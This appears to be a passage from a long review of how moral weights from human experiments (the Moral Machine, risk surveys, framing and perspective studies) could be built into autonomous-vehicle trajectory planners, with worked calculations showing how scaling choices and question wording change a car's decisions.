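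The table shows how much a good agent, a lawful deed or a good outcome raised the rating on the ten-point scale. The students' figures reflect what they personally found acceptable.

| Participants and format | Agent | Deed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, text (2025) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Ethicists, text (2026) | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Ethicists, video (2026) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Students, 360-degree video (2026) | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

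Character had the largest effect overall. Among all the ethicists, the difference between good and bad agents was 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for consequences and 0.07 for deeds. Deeds had almost no effect on average because ethicists who watched the clips preferred lawful driving, while those who read the stories preferred the violations. Among the students, the effects were 1.16 standard deviations for character, 0.31 for deeds and 0.26 for consequences.

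The reversal for deeds is a problem for anyone who wants to assign a weight to lawfulness. Philosophers who read almost the same stories a year earlier had treated lawfulness as the most important factor. The 2026 paper offers no firm explanation but suggests that readers may have seen rolling past a stop sign as trivial compared with cruelty or a collision. The weight changed from 2.7 to −1.4 between similar groups of experts, so it is not ready for use in a vehicle.

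The weight on character is more stable but harder to apply. The bad drivers in the two original stories were an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards a stray dog, and a car can't have these traits. *Goodness behind a wheel* suggests expressing good character through driving style, such as gentle braking and courtesy at intersections. That may be a good idea, but participants were reacting to cruelty, so their ratings don't show how much they would value gentle braking. The paper also warns that such strong portrayals may have inflated the effect of character, and calls for first-person experiments before anyone bases an algorithm on that effect.

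Raters also judge a single act after learning its result, whereas a car must choose between several acts while the results are uncertain. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that people may blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk, a phenomenon called moral luck. A car that learned from such ratings could reproduce this bias.

### Everyday decisions and rare crashes

These difficulties do not affect the case for studying ordinary driving. In Autonomous Vehicle International, Cecchini points to decisions that drivers make every day, such as whether to exceed the speed limit or pull over for an ambulance. Dubljević adds that these decisions matter because they can lead to life-or-death situations. For example, a car that slows down early near a school may never have to choose whom to hit. Small errors in everyday decisions also add up across a fleet and could do more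 harm than a large error in a dilemma that almost never occurs.

This is a good reason to measure everyday judgments, but not to apply the results to crashes, because an earlier experiment suggests that the weights change with the stakes. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, had 786 people rate two stories. In the low-stakes story, a man who may have syphilis either lies to his wife or tells her the truth. In the high-stakes story, a passenger on a hijacked plane either calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone else on board lives or dies. The deed mattered most in the low-stakes story, raising the rating by 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 for the consequences. In the high-stakes story, the consequences mattered more than the deed, raising the rating by 2.9 points, compared with 1.5.

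The two stories differ in much more than their stakes, so the experiment doesn't prove that the stakes caused the reversal. It does show that weights from one kind of situation can be badly wrong for another. For example, a car using weights from the syphilis story would give honesty and rule-following far more weight than survival.

Agreement between people may not carry over to life-and-death cases either. The traffic studies found no clear sign that people with different ethical theories weigh the components differently. *Goodness behind a wheel* treats this as encouraging for AV design but leaves open whether it holds when lives are at stake. In the syphilis story, a preference for consequentialist principles also made practically no difference to the weight people gave to consequences. In the hijacking story, however, the effect of the consequences grew by about one point for each standard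 deviation increase in that preference. Ratings of everyday driving could still help designers decide how a car should approach a yellow light or respond to an ambulance, but not how many traffic rules it may break to save a life.

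## Putting the weights into a vehicle that faces uncertain outcomes

In most of these experiments, people know exactly what each option leads to, whereas a vehicle has only estimates. It might calculate a probability of 0.80 that it will hit a man if it stays in its lane, and 0.65 that it will hit a boy if it swerves. In ordinary driving, the probabilities are far smaller. To use weights from an experiment, the software must combine them with these probabilities.

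The usual planning rule is Goodall's severity total with an added weight for each person:

expected cost of a path = sum over all possible collisions of (probability × severity × weight)

Severity could run from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead), and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road while another car with two occupants approaches. A collision would have a severity of 0.6 for the cyclist and 0.3 for each occupant, and everyone has a weight of 1:

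- Passing close to the cyclist: (0.10 × 0.6) + (0.02 × 0.3 × 2) = 0.072
- Passing close to the oncoming car: (0.04 × 0.6) + (0.06 × 0.3 × 2) = 0.060

The autonomous vehicle moves towards the oncoming car. If the oncoming car's two occupants were children and a child had a weight of 2, the totals would be 0.084 for the cyclist and 0.096 for the oncoming car, and the autonomous vehicle would move towards the cyclist.

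According to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), Google and later Waymo described a rule of this kind in a series of patents. The patents do not specify who decides how bad each outcome is, or by what method.

### Values without a zero

The obstacle model from the 2017 driving experiment gave the man a value of 2.12 and the boy 2.76. If a collision would kill either of them, severity is 1 in both cases and the rule gives:

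- Endangering the man: 0.80 × 2.12 = 1.70
- Endangering the boy: 0.65 × 2.76 = 1.79

The car endangers the man. But the choice model fixes only the difference between the two values, so adding 5 to both changes none of its predictions. The costs, however, change:

- Endangering the man: 0.80 × 7.12 = 5.70
- Endangering the boy: 0.65 × 7.76 = 5.04

Now the car endangers the boy. The experiment cannot show which version is right, because both fit every recorded choice equally well. Adding any number above about 0.65, not just 5, reverses the decision.

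Temperature scales have the same property. A room at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees. Differences on such a scale are meaningful but ratios are not, and the planning rule uses a ratio. The car endangers the man only if the boy's value is more than 0.80/0.65, or 1.23, times the man's. The ratio of the boy's value to the man's is 1.30 with the published values and 1.09 after adding 5 to each.

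Larger additions push the ratio towards 1, until the car simply minimises the probability of a collision. Subtractions push the ratio away from 1. If a designer subtracted 2.12 from both values, the man's value would be zero, and the car would accept his certain death to avoid any risk to the boy. If the designer subtracted 2.5, the man's value would be negative, and the car would lower its total cost by hitting him.

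### The empty lane as zero

The problem arises because the rule leaves out an outcome. If the car has a 0.80 probability of hitting the man, it has a 0.20 probability of hitting nobody. That outcome needs a value on the same scale, which the rule implicitly sets to zero. The 2017 experiment included an empty lane, so a designer could subtract the empty lane's value from every other value. Adding 5 to the whole scale would then change nothing, because the empty lane's value would also rise by 5.

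This makes the calculation consistent, but the new zero is hard to measure. The estimated distance between a person and an empty lane depends on how often drivers hit something by mistake. They did so in 2.8% of empty-lane trials when they had four seconds to decide and in 12.0% when they had one second. These rates correspond to gaps of 3.55 and 1.99 on the logistic scale. The table uses each gap as a rough stand-in for the man's distance from the empty lane and keeps the boy's value 0.64 higher.

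| Error rate | Man's value | Boy's value | Cost of endangering the man (0.80) | Cost of endangering the boy (0.65) | Car endangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 3.55 | 4.19 | 2.84 | 2.72 | the boy |
| 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 1.71 | the man |

The decision changes at an error rate of about 6%. The 2.8% rate represents only about three mistakes, so three more would have brought it close to 6%. If drivers had made no mistakes, the gap would have been infinite, and the car would have treated the man and the boy as equally valuable. None of these effects depends on how drivers valued the man or the boy.

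Surveys that vary the number of victims are a better source of weights. Respondents in the Swedish road-safety survey treated one ten-year-old pedestrian as equal to 3.3 seventy-year-olds, a ratio that a planner could use. Using it still assumes that people value a risk to one person in proportion to its probability.

### Odds are not ratios of value

Choice probabilities do not directly give a ratio of values. As Noothigattu and colleagues warned, a 90% preference for one option does not mean that it has nine times the value of the other. For example, nearly everyone would rather lose €99 than €100, perhaps by odds of a thousand to one, even though the second loss is only about 1% larger.

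The mistake is easy to make because a logistic model's values can be expressed as odds. Raising e to the power of each value turns 2.12 for the man and 2.76 for the boy into 8.33 and 15.80. These numbers give the same 65.5% chance of saving the boy as the original values (15.80 divided by the sum of both). Their ratio of 1.9 means only that the model predicts drivers will save the boy 1.9 times as often as the man. Because the new numbers are always positive, they seem to have a true zero. Using them as weights would make the boy count 1.9 times as much as the man, and the car would again endanger the man.

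Even with a true zero and correct ratios, the unit would still be arbitrary. A planner weighs one person's risk against another's, and also weighs risk against travel time and comfort. Halving every value changes no decision between the man and the boy, but it makes all risks count half as much against a delay. In the 2017 experiment, the range of values roughly halved when drivers had one second instead of four. Unless somebody rescaled the one-second values, a car using them would accept about twice as much risk to save the same time.

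### What people choose when the harm is uncertain

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by including probabilities in the question. If people judge by expected harm and find a 0.80 risk to a man and a 0.65 risk to a boy equally bad, they give the boy about 1.23 times the man's weight. The evidence suggests that people consider both the probability of a collision and the number of victims, but do not consistently minimise expected harm.

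The best match for this problem is *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), which gave 1,011 US residents one dilemma each. The percentages are reported in Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024). In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would still do so. The share fell gradually as their chance of escaping rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, reaching 49% at 80%. At that point the trolley would kill one of the five on average, the same number as on the other track, so someone who minimises expected deaths should be indifferent.

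A further study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The single worker always faced a 1% probability of an accident, and the group faced 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. The choices were practically the same as in the trolley cases, with 90% endangering the single worker when the probabilities were equal. This suggests that dilemma judgments can be applied to small risks, at least where only numbers differ.

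The result still does not show that people minimise expected deaths. At a probability of 0.5, diverting the trolley saves an average of 1.5 lives, so everyone who minimises expected deaths should divert it, yet support had already fallen. People may have different thresholds, or each may answer with some randomness, and one answer per person is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The experiment also never tested a case where aiming at the group would lead to fewer expected deaths. For example, a 0.1 probability of hitting five people gives 0.5 expected deaths, compared with 1 for hitting one person with certainty, so a car that minimises expected deaths would have to aim at the group.

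de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program their own car, which could hit a wall and endanger its driver or carry on and endanger five pedestrians. The risk was a stated chance of serious injury, including death. In the first of four experiments, 94 participants faced the same risk as the pedestrians, from 10% to 90%. Expected harm is then always five times greater for the pedestrians, and the absolute difference grows with the risk, so participants should have swerved at least as often when the risk was high. They swerved less often.

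In the second experiment, the two risks varied independently. The 276 participants swerved more often when the pedestrians' risk was high and less often when their own risk was high. In the third, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should swerve. If every life counts equally, the threshold should be a fifth of the driver's risk, for example 10% when the driver faces 50%. On average, the threshold participants chose rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it, so they did not simply protect themselves.

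However, these thresholds can't be used directly as weights. Participants could also tell the car always to hit the wall or always to drive at the pedestrians, and the team counted these answers as thresholds of 0 and 100. If half the participants gave each answer, the average would be 50, even though nobody had traded one risk against the other. In the fourth experiment, with 200 participants, people swerved more often after learning that most others did, so a weight based on such answers partly reflects what people believe others do.

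Krügel and Uhl's 2024 survey of 1,807 people in Germany comes closer to ordinary driving. Each participant moved a self-driving car left or right between two other road users, in 99 steps. The total probability of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants gave more room to the car with more people in it. When one side had a single passenger, participants moved the empty self-driving car about two steps away from the other side for each additional passenger there.

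Participants who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car positioned it in much the same way, although this raised their own risk. In a follow-up with about a hundred of them, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest for the car, so few can have taken the extra risk by mistake. Earlier surveys found that people were reluctant to buy self-sacrificing cars when death was certain. Krügel and Uhl take their result as a sign that this reluctance may be weaker when the risk is small. They add that the participants had nothing at stake and that researchers should check the result in an experiment with money.

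The survey shows that people reject pure collision avoidance, but it does not show that they minimise expected deaths. Participants saw collision probabilities as red bars without numbers. If each probability falls exponentially with distance, the position with the fewest expected deaths depends on the logarithm of the passenger ratio. Going from one passenger to two would then shift that position as far as going from two to four. The team fitted a straight line and did not compare the positions participants chose with this optimum.

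A later study by the same two researchers, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, covered almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority made choices that did not minimise the probability of an accident, and preferences were very similar across cultures. The Moral Machine's three clusters of countries differ mostly in how strongly people weigh characteristics such as age and status. A planner that does not use those characteristics may therefore need fewer country-specific settings.

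People may also care about what the car does, apart from whom it endangers. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) examined judgments in two studies with 1,638 participants, both when the probabilities were known and when they were unknown. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, the car could either brake in its lane or swerve. The main finding, given in the paper's subtitle, was "a preference for defaults". A sum of probability, severity and personal weight cannot represent this preference without an added penalty for swerving, like the starting-lane term in the 2017 model.

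### Moral Machine answers as degrees of belief

Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a system that takes its numbers directly from the Moral Machine. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward combines two moral theories, each with a credence, meaning a degree of belief in that theory:

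reward of an action = sum over both theories of (credence × the theory's score for the action)

The programmers set the scores by hand. In a trolley case with one person on the side track and X people ahead, diverting the trolley scores −1 under utilitarianism and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, where the act itself is judged, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. If the credence is 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in deontology, and three people are ahead, diverting scores (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × −1) = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.9 × −3 = −2.7, so the program diverts the trolley.

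The credences come from a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic model that gives each option a strength and predicts choices from the difference between two strengths. The team selected Moral Machine dilemmas with one person against two to five people, or two against three to five, and measured how strongly visitors preferred to save the larger group. For each pair of group sizes, they used the strength of this preference as the credence in utilitarianism.

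Thapa and colleagues never multiply strengths by collision probabilities, so they do not need a true zero, though their credences do have the problem with odds. If 90% of visitors save the larger group, the reward formula gives utilitarianism nine times the influence of deontology. But visitors who save three people instead of one have not said that they are utilitarians, or how confident they are in the theory.

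A score of −1 may also mean different things in different theories. The team therefore replaced the plain sum with two voting methods from earlier work by Ecoffet and Lehman. In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes scaled by its credence. Variance voting rescales each theory's scores by how much they vary.

The two methods can lead to different decisions even with identical credences. With one person on the side track and two ahead, the program diverted the trolley under Nash voting but not under variance voting. With two on the side track and three ahead, it diverted the trolley only under variance voting. These decisions therefore depended on the designers' choice of method as well as on measured preferences.

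The team tested the system only in a simulated grid where an agent could walk to a switch and divert a trolley. The simulation contained no vehicle dynamics, injuries or collision probabilities. The agent diverted the trolley more often with credences from the Moral Machine than with random credences, and the team describes this behavior as closer to human decisions. They did not compare the agent's decisions with human choices they hadn't used to estimate the credences.

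### Claims, valences and physical harm

Ethical Valence Theory separates the severity of an injury from the weight of the person who suffers it. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on the vehicle to be kept safe. A valence is a weight that strengthens or weakens this claim based on, for example, the person's age or type of vehicle. A moral profile is the rule for deciding between competing claims.

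In normal driving, the planner gives each action a reward for progress and subtracts costs for breaking traffic rules and for approaching other road users. The valence multiplies the cost of approaching someone, so the car keeps more distance from people with strong claims. If the planner predicts that every action will lead to a collision, it stops considering progress and calculates harm:

harm to a person = vulnerability × change in speed during the collision

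expected harm = sum over possible outcomes of (probability × harm)

This scale has a true zero, because someone whose speed does not change suffers no harm. The vulnerability constant reflects how likely that type of road user is to be seriously injured in that type of collision.

The planner then applies its profile. A utilitarian profile minimises the total of valence × expected harm. A contractarian profile, inspired by John Rawls, reduces the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. It also prohibits breaking traffic rules or endangering bystanders, for instance by driving onto a sidewalk. An egalitarian profile adds a penalty for unequal harms.

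In this invented example, the car's choice depends on both the valences and the profile. If the car brakes, the expected harm is 0.50 for a pedestrian and 0.10 for the passenger. If it swerves, the expected harm is 0.20 for the pedestrian and 0.45 for the passenger. With equal valences, the car brakes under the utilitarian profile because braking has the lower total expected harm (0.60 versus 0.65). Under the contractarian profile, it swerves if both options meet the profile's other conditions, because the worse-off person's expected harm is lower (0.45 versus 0.50). The car also swerves under the utilitarian profile if the pedestrian's valence is more than about 1.17 times the passenger's.

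The valences would therefore have to be quite precise, but Evans and colleagues provide no numbers. They suggest agreeing on the right decision in a set of standard cases and then searching for valences that produce those decisions. They want the valences to reflect what the public finds acceptable, and they warn against using them to measure a person's popularity. They present the equations but no test of the weighted planner, so readers cannot tell from the chapter how it would drive.

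### Distributing risk without personal features

The most developed of the three systems, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network estimates the probabilities by predicting where other road users will go. The harm estimates are based on US crash records and depend on speed, mass, collision angle and area of impact, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The system does not weigh personal characteristics. The team left out age and gender, partly to comply with ethics committees and the law in many countries.

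For each road user, the planner first calculates the change in speed:

change in speed of A = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed

In a head-on collision at a relative speed of 20 metres per second, a 1.5-tonne car changes speed by about 18 metres per second and a 15-tonne truck by about 2. A logistic function then converts the change in speed into the probability of a serious injury, which the planner can multiply by the probability of a collision. The choice models also use a logistic function, but the team fitted this one to injuries instead of choices.

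The planner generates many possible trajectories and sorts them into four levels of validity. It accepts one that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if nothing better is available. Among the remaining trajectories, it usually minimises a sum of costs for risk, comfort and mobility. If no valid trajectory exists, it considers risk alone. The risk cost combines four principles:

- **Bayes:** the average risk of all road users should be low.
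- **Equality:** the differences between their risks should be small.
- **Maximin:** the worst possible harm should be small, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** the risk of people who cause the danger counts for less.

These principles can conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives two people risks of 0.02 and 0.10, and another gives both a risk of 0.07. The first is better under the Bayes principle because its average risk is 0.06 instead of 0.07. The second is better under the equality principle because the difference in risk is 0 instead of 0.08. If both principles have the same weight and we ignore the other two, the second trajectory has the better score, 0.07 against 0.14 (lower is better), although it is more dangerous overall.

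Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected, among other things, that some principles had lost their original context and could directly oppose each other.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight as an example and want the real values to be set through user studies and public agreement. The planner would then use people's answers to questions about fairness, such as how much extra total risk they would accept for a more equal distribution of risk. Researchers cannot get these answers from the experiments on age, gender and status.

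The team compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each type of road user. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks under the ethical one. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. The team attributes this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

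Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner considers risk only from the car's perspective. The danger can look different to another driver, who may not have noticed the car overtaking in their blind spot and may move into its path. The team simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that estimates risk from both perspectives. When it minimised the average of the two instead of the car's own risk, the risk cost for each other road user fell by 8% to 22%, and the car's own rose by 7% to 9%. The team assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage.

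### Recognising who is in front of the car

Weights for age or status are useful only if the car can recognise these characteristics. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) names perception and classification errors as the main failure modes of deployed AVs. If a car used weights for personal characteristics, such errors could also cause it to assign a person the wrong weight.

Return to the man and the boy, with the published values and risks of 0.80 and 0.65. Suppose the car is certain about the man but thinks the other figure might be a short adult. It can average the two possible values:

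expected value = (probability of a boy × 2.76) + (probability of a man × 2.12)

The car endangers the man only if its classifier assigns a probability of at least 76% that the other figure is a boy. Below that, it endangers the other figure, even if a boy is by far the most likely label. A car that acted on the most likely label would switch at 50%. A designer would have to choose between these methods, and would need to know how reliable the classifier's percentages are for small figures seen briefly or in the dark.

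Status is even harder to detect, because a camera image doesn't show a person's occupation. The software would have to guess it from clothing or belongings, so the car would protect people who look wealthy. The number of people in another vehicle is a more realistic input. Krügel and Uhl point out that connected cars could transmit it to one another.

Krügel reports that engineers have cited technical limits as a reason to reject dilemma-based design altogether. Sensor data always contain noise, and in 2019 Winfield and colleagues considered it impossible, with the technology of the time, to build a car that reliably chooses between two unethical outcomes in real traffic. Krügel adds that many AVs are not even designed to detect collisions reliably. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her as it pulled over.

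### What companies and regulators have disclosed

No developer or regulator appears to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 that vehicles on the road use weights from people's moral choices. The strongest hints of any weighting come from older Google and Waymo patents, from 2014 to 2019, though a patent does not show that a company uses the idea. These patents describe giving pedestrians extra consideration, in addition to the rule for expected cost. Another Google patent describes a car that keeps more distance from a truck, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side, or that leaves more room for vulnerable road users. These adjustments depend on the type of road user, not on age or status.

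Safety statistics also do not determine how a vehicle should divide risk between passengers, cyclists and other drivers. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's published data suggest much lower rates of injury and property damage than for human drivers, but a low overall rate is compatible with many ways of dividing the remaining risk.

Regulators have mostly addressed the total amount of risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and focus on harm to human life and limb. A German regulation sometimes uses this definition and sometimes treats safety as a complete absence of risk, which no moving vehicle can achieve. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act is the most consistent of the four but doesn't explicitly define safety or risk. Developers can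 use a limit on unreasonable risk to judge when a car is too dangerous, but not to decide whom it should endanger less when two acceptable paths remain.

A planner has implicit weights even if its developer never chooses any. If it only minimises the probability of a collision, it gives a crash with a full minibus the same weight as a crash with a lone driver. Most participants in Krügel and Uhl's surveys rejected that policy.

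## How the way of asking changes the numbers

A planner needs one value for each weight, but the value researchers obtain depends partly on how they ask. It can change with the answer options, the picture shown, or even the day people are asked. Adding a neutral answer to a forced choice causes one of the largest changes.

### A third option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask for equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this was why its results showed preferences for women over men and for executives over homeless people. They asked 2,352 people from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain about eight of the site's nine factors, one at a time. About half, picked at random, faced a forced choice, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could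 also answer that cars should treat both groups equally.

Of the participants forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Half the participants were randomly assigned to each version, so the two groups should have held similar views. Most of those who saved women in the first version would therefore probably have chosen equal treatment in the second.

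People who believe gender should not count may have saved the women only to break the tie. If nearly everyone breaks the tie the same way, the result looks like a strong preference. In a logistic model, 87.7% corresponds to a weight of 1.96 for being a woman. A modeller could instead use the second version and count each request for equal treatment as half a vote for each side. Even if the remaining 2.1% all wanted to save women, women would get 51% of the votes and a weight of 0.04.

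Under forced choice, participants' preferences were in the same direction as in the Moral Machine, but the effect of gender was much larger, at 0.75 (87.7% minus 12.3%). Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, while visitors to the Moral Machine website could also base their choice on the lane or the traffic signal.

Participants might have liked the third option only because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law.

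In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One was programmed to use only features of the situation, such as the number of victims and whether the car has to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. But the second car combined all the personal features, so participants could not choose a car that protected children without also favouring the rich.

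Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race. If the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. They argue that the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status.

### Loaded words and sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team answered in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They point out that visitors who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided by other features. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. They concede that visitors could not state this view explicitly.

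Their main objection is to the wording. In the first study, two of the answers contained the word "kill", while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. An equally accurate third answer would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. The second study used wording between these extremes, and the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports a fall from 77.3% to 61.1% for age. The wording may not explain the whole fall, because the second study also used a different sample, without British participants.

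Awad and colleagues then presented previously unpublished data. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. The team analysed the final positions from 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. The table compares the three formats.

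| Preference | Forced choice on the website | Third option, first study | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong | Not asked | Favours humans |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Favours more lives | Favours more lives |
| Young over old | Strong | Equal treatment | Favours the young |
| Lawful over unlawful | Strong | Equal treatment | Favours the lawful |
| High status over low | Clear | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
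| Women over men | Weak | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Fit over unfit | Weak | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Staying on course over swerving | Weak | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |

The sliders avoid the loaded wording but introduce another bias. Each one started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference, not in the middle. A visitor who had spared the young in both age dilemmas would have found the age slider already set towards the young, and people tend to stay close to a suggested value. The team found the same pattern when it included only visitors who had moved the slider in question, but the starting position could still have influenced where they moved it.

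The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. In both teams' studies, when people can ask for equal treatment, most do so for gender, fitness and status. On status, Awad and colleagues accept that the website's dilemmas may have revealed a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. The teams disagree mainly about age and, to a lesser extent, lawfulness.

### Impartiality needs a decision rule

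A modeller who accepts these results could set the weight on gender to zero. If the car must then hit either a man or a woman, both outcomes have the same utility, so the utilities don't determine which one to choose. Paulo and colleagues argue that "equal treatment" hides this problem. They prefer "impartiality", a term they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial if the victims' personal characteristics do not influence it. Impartiality rules out certain reasons for a choice but does not determine the choice, so the car also needs a decision rule.

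Suppose the car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. It could choose at random, always stay on course, or alternate, staying on course in one emergency and swerving in the next. All three rules ignore gender, but only the random choice gives the two people an equal chance of surviving this emergency. If the car always stays on course, the woman dies because she is in its path.

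Some dilemmas need a combination of rules. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule to save as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction, and a random choice among all three paths would kill both people a third of the time. The car could first discard the path that kills both and then choose at random between left and right.

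Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine questions each to find out which impartial rule people like. The questions used three dilemmas, between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third answer each time. Participants chose inaction in 76% of the questions that offered it, random choice in 67% and alternation in 61%.

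These percentages are higher for inaction, but no question let people choose between two of the rules. Someone who chose inaction in one question and random choice in another has not said which is better. A direct comparison would be easy to run and more useful to a designer. If people preferred inaction, the car would need something like the starting-lane term from the 2017 driving experiment, but adopted deliberately as a tie-breaker.

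Other researchers have studied random choice. De Freitas and Cikara (2021), in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*, found that people were morally outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular group, even when it was not the group they favoured. Cars that chose their victims at random caused less outrage. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) also found a preference for random outcomes, including in decisions with real incentives. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may like random choice only because it is impartial. Their own results fit this, since inaction is also impartial and did at least as well as random choice.

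Participants' choices depended more on the dilemma than on the rule. They chose the impartial answer in 90% of the questions about gender, 74% of those about status and only 41% of those about age. In the other 59% of the age questions, they saved the child. The share choosing equal treatment of young and old therefore falls as the neutral answer becomes more concrete, from 77% when it promises equality to 61% when it says that the car will ignore age and 41% when it spells out a rule. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the wording explains the difference, though their sample was also much smaller.

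### The respondent's place in the scene

People's answers also depend on who they imagine being. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, the car had to kill either one pedestrian or its only passenger. Participants who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian in 23% of cases, compared with 32% for those who imagined being the passenger and 31% for observers. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that this bias is limited, because most people sacrificed the passenger even when they imagined being the passenger.

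The effect was larger in the seventh study, in which 128 people in a Danish laboratory judged 28 dilemmas from each of the three perspectives. Imagining themselves as the passenger instead of the pedestrian multiplied the odds of sacrificing pedestrians by 2.87, while adding a second passenger to the car multiplied those odds by 2.24. On the logistic scale, these are weights of 1.05 and 0.81, so the respondent's imagined position mattered more than a second passenger. Everyone took all three perspectives, which may have exaggerated the effect by making it obvious what the researchers were varying.

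Frank and colleagues also compared quick, intuitive answers with slower, deliberate ones. In the first study, participants with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, and those with thirty seconds did so in 36.5%. When the car carried two passengers, 4% of the hurried participants who imagined being the pedestrian chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 60% of the deliberate ones. The team concluded that people who have time to think care more about the number of lives, while hurried people follow a simple rule against harming pedestrians.

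Part of this gap may come from how the team selected the data. The survey software did not enforce the time limits, so the team excluded anyone in the hurried group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the deliberate group who took less, a quarter of the participants in the first study. If people who think the car should obviously spare the pedestrian tend to answer fast, the exclusions removed many of them from the deliberate group only. The effect was smaller in the laboratory, where the software enforced the limits and the team excluded nobody. Hurrying multiplied the odds of sacrificing pedestrians by 0.71 in the laboratory, compared with 0.44 in the first study.

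Small details of a drawing can change a weight. In the fifth study, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian, even though the picture showed no steering wheel and the instructions said that the car drove itself. Frank and colleagues think people held the passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

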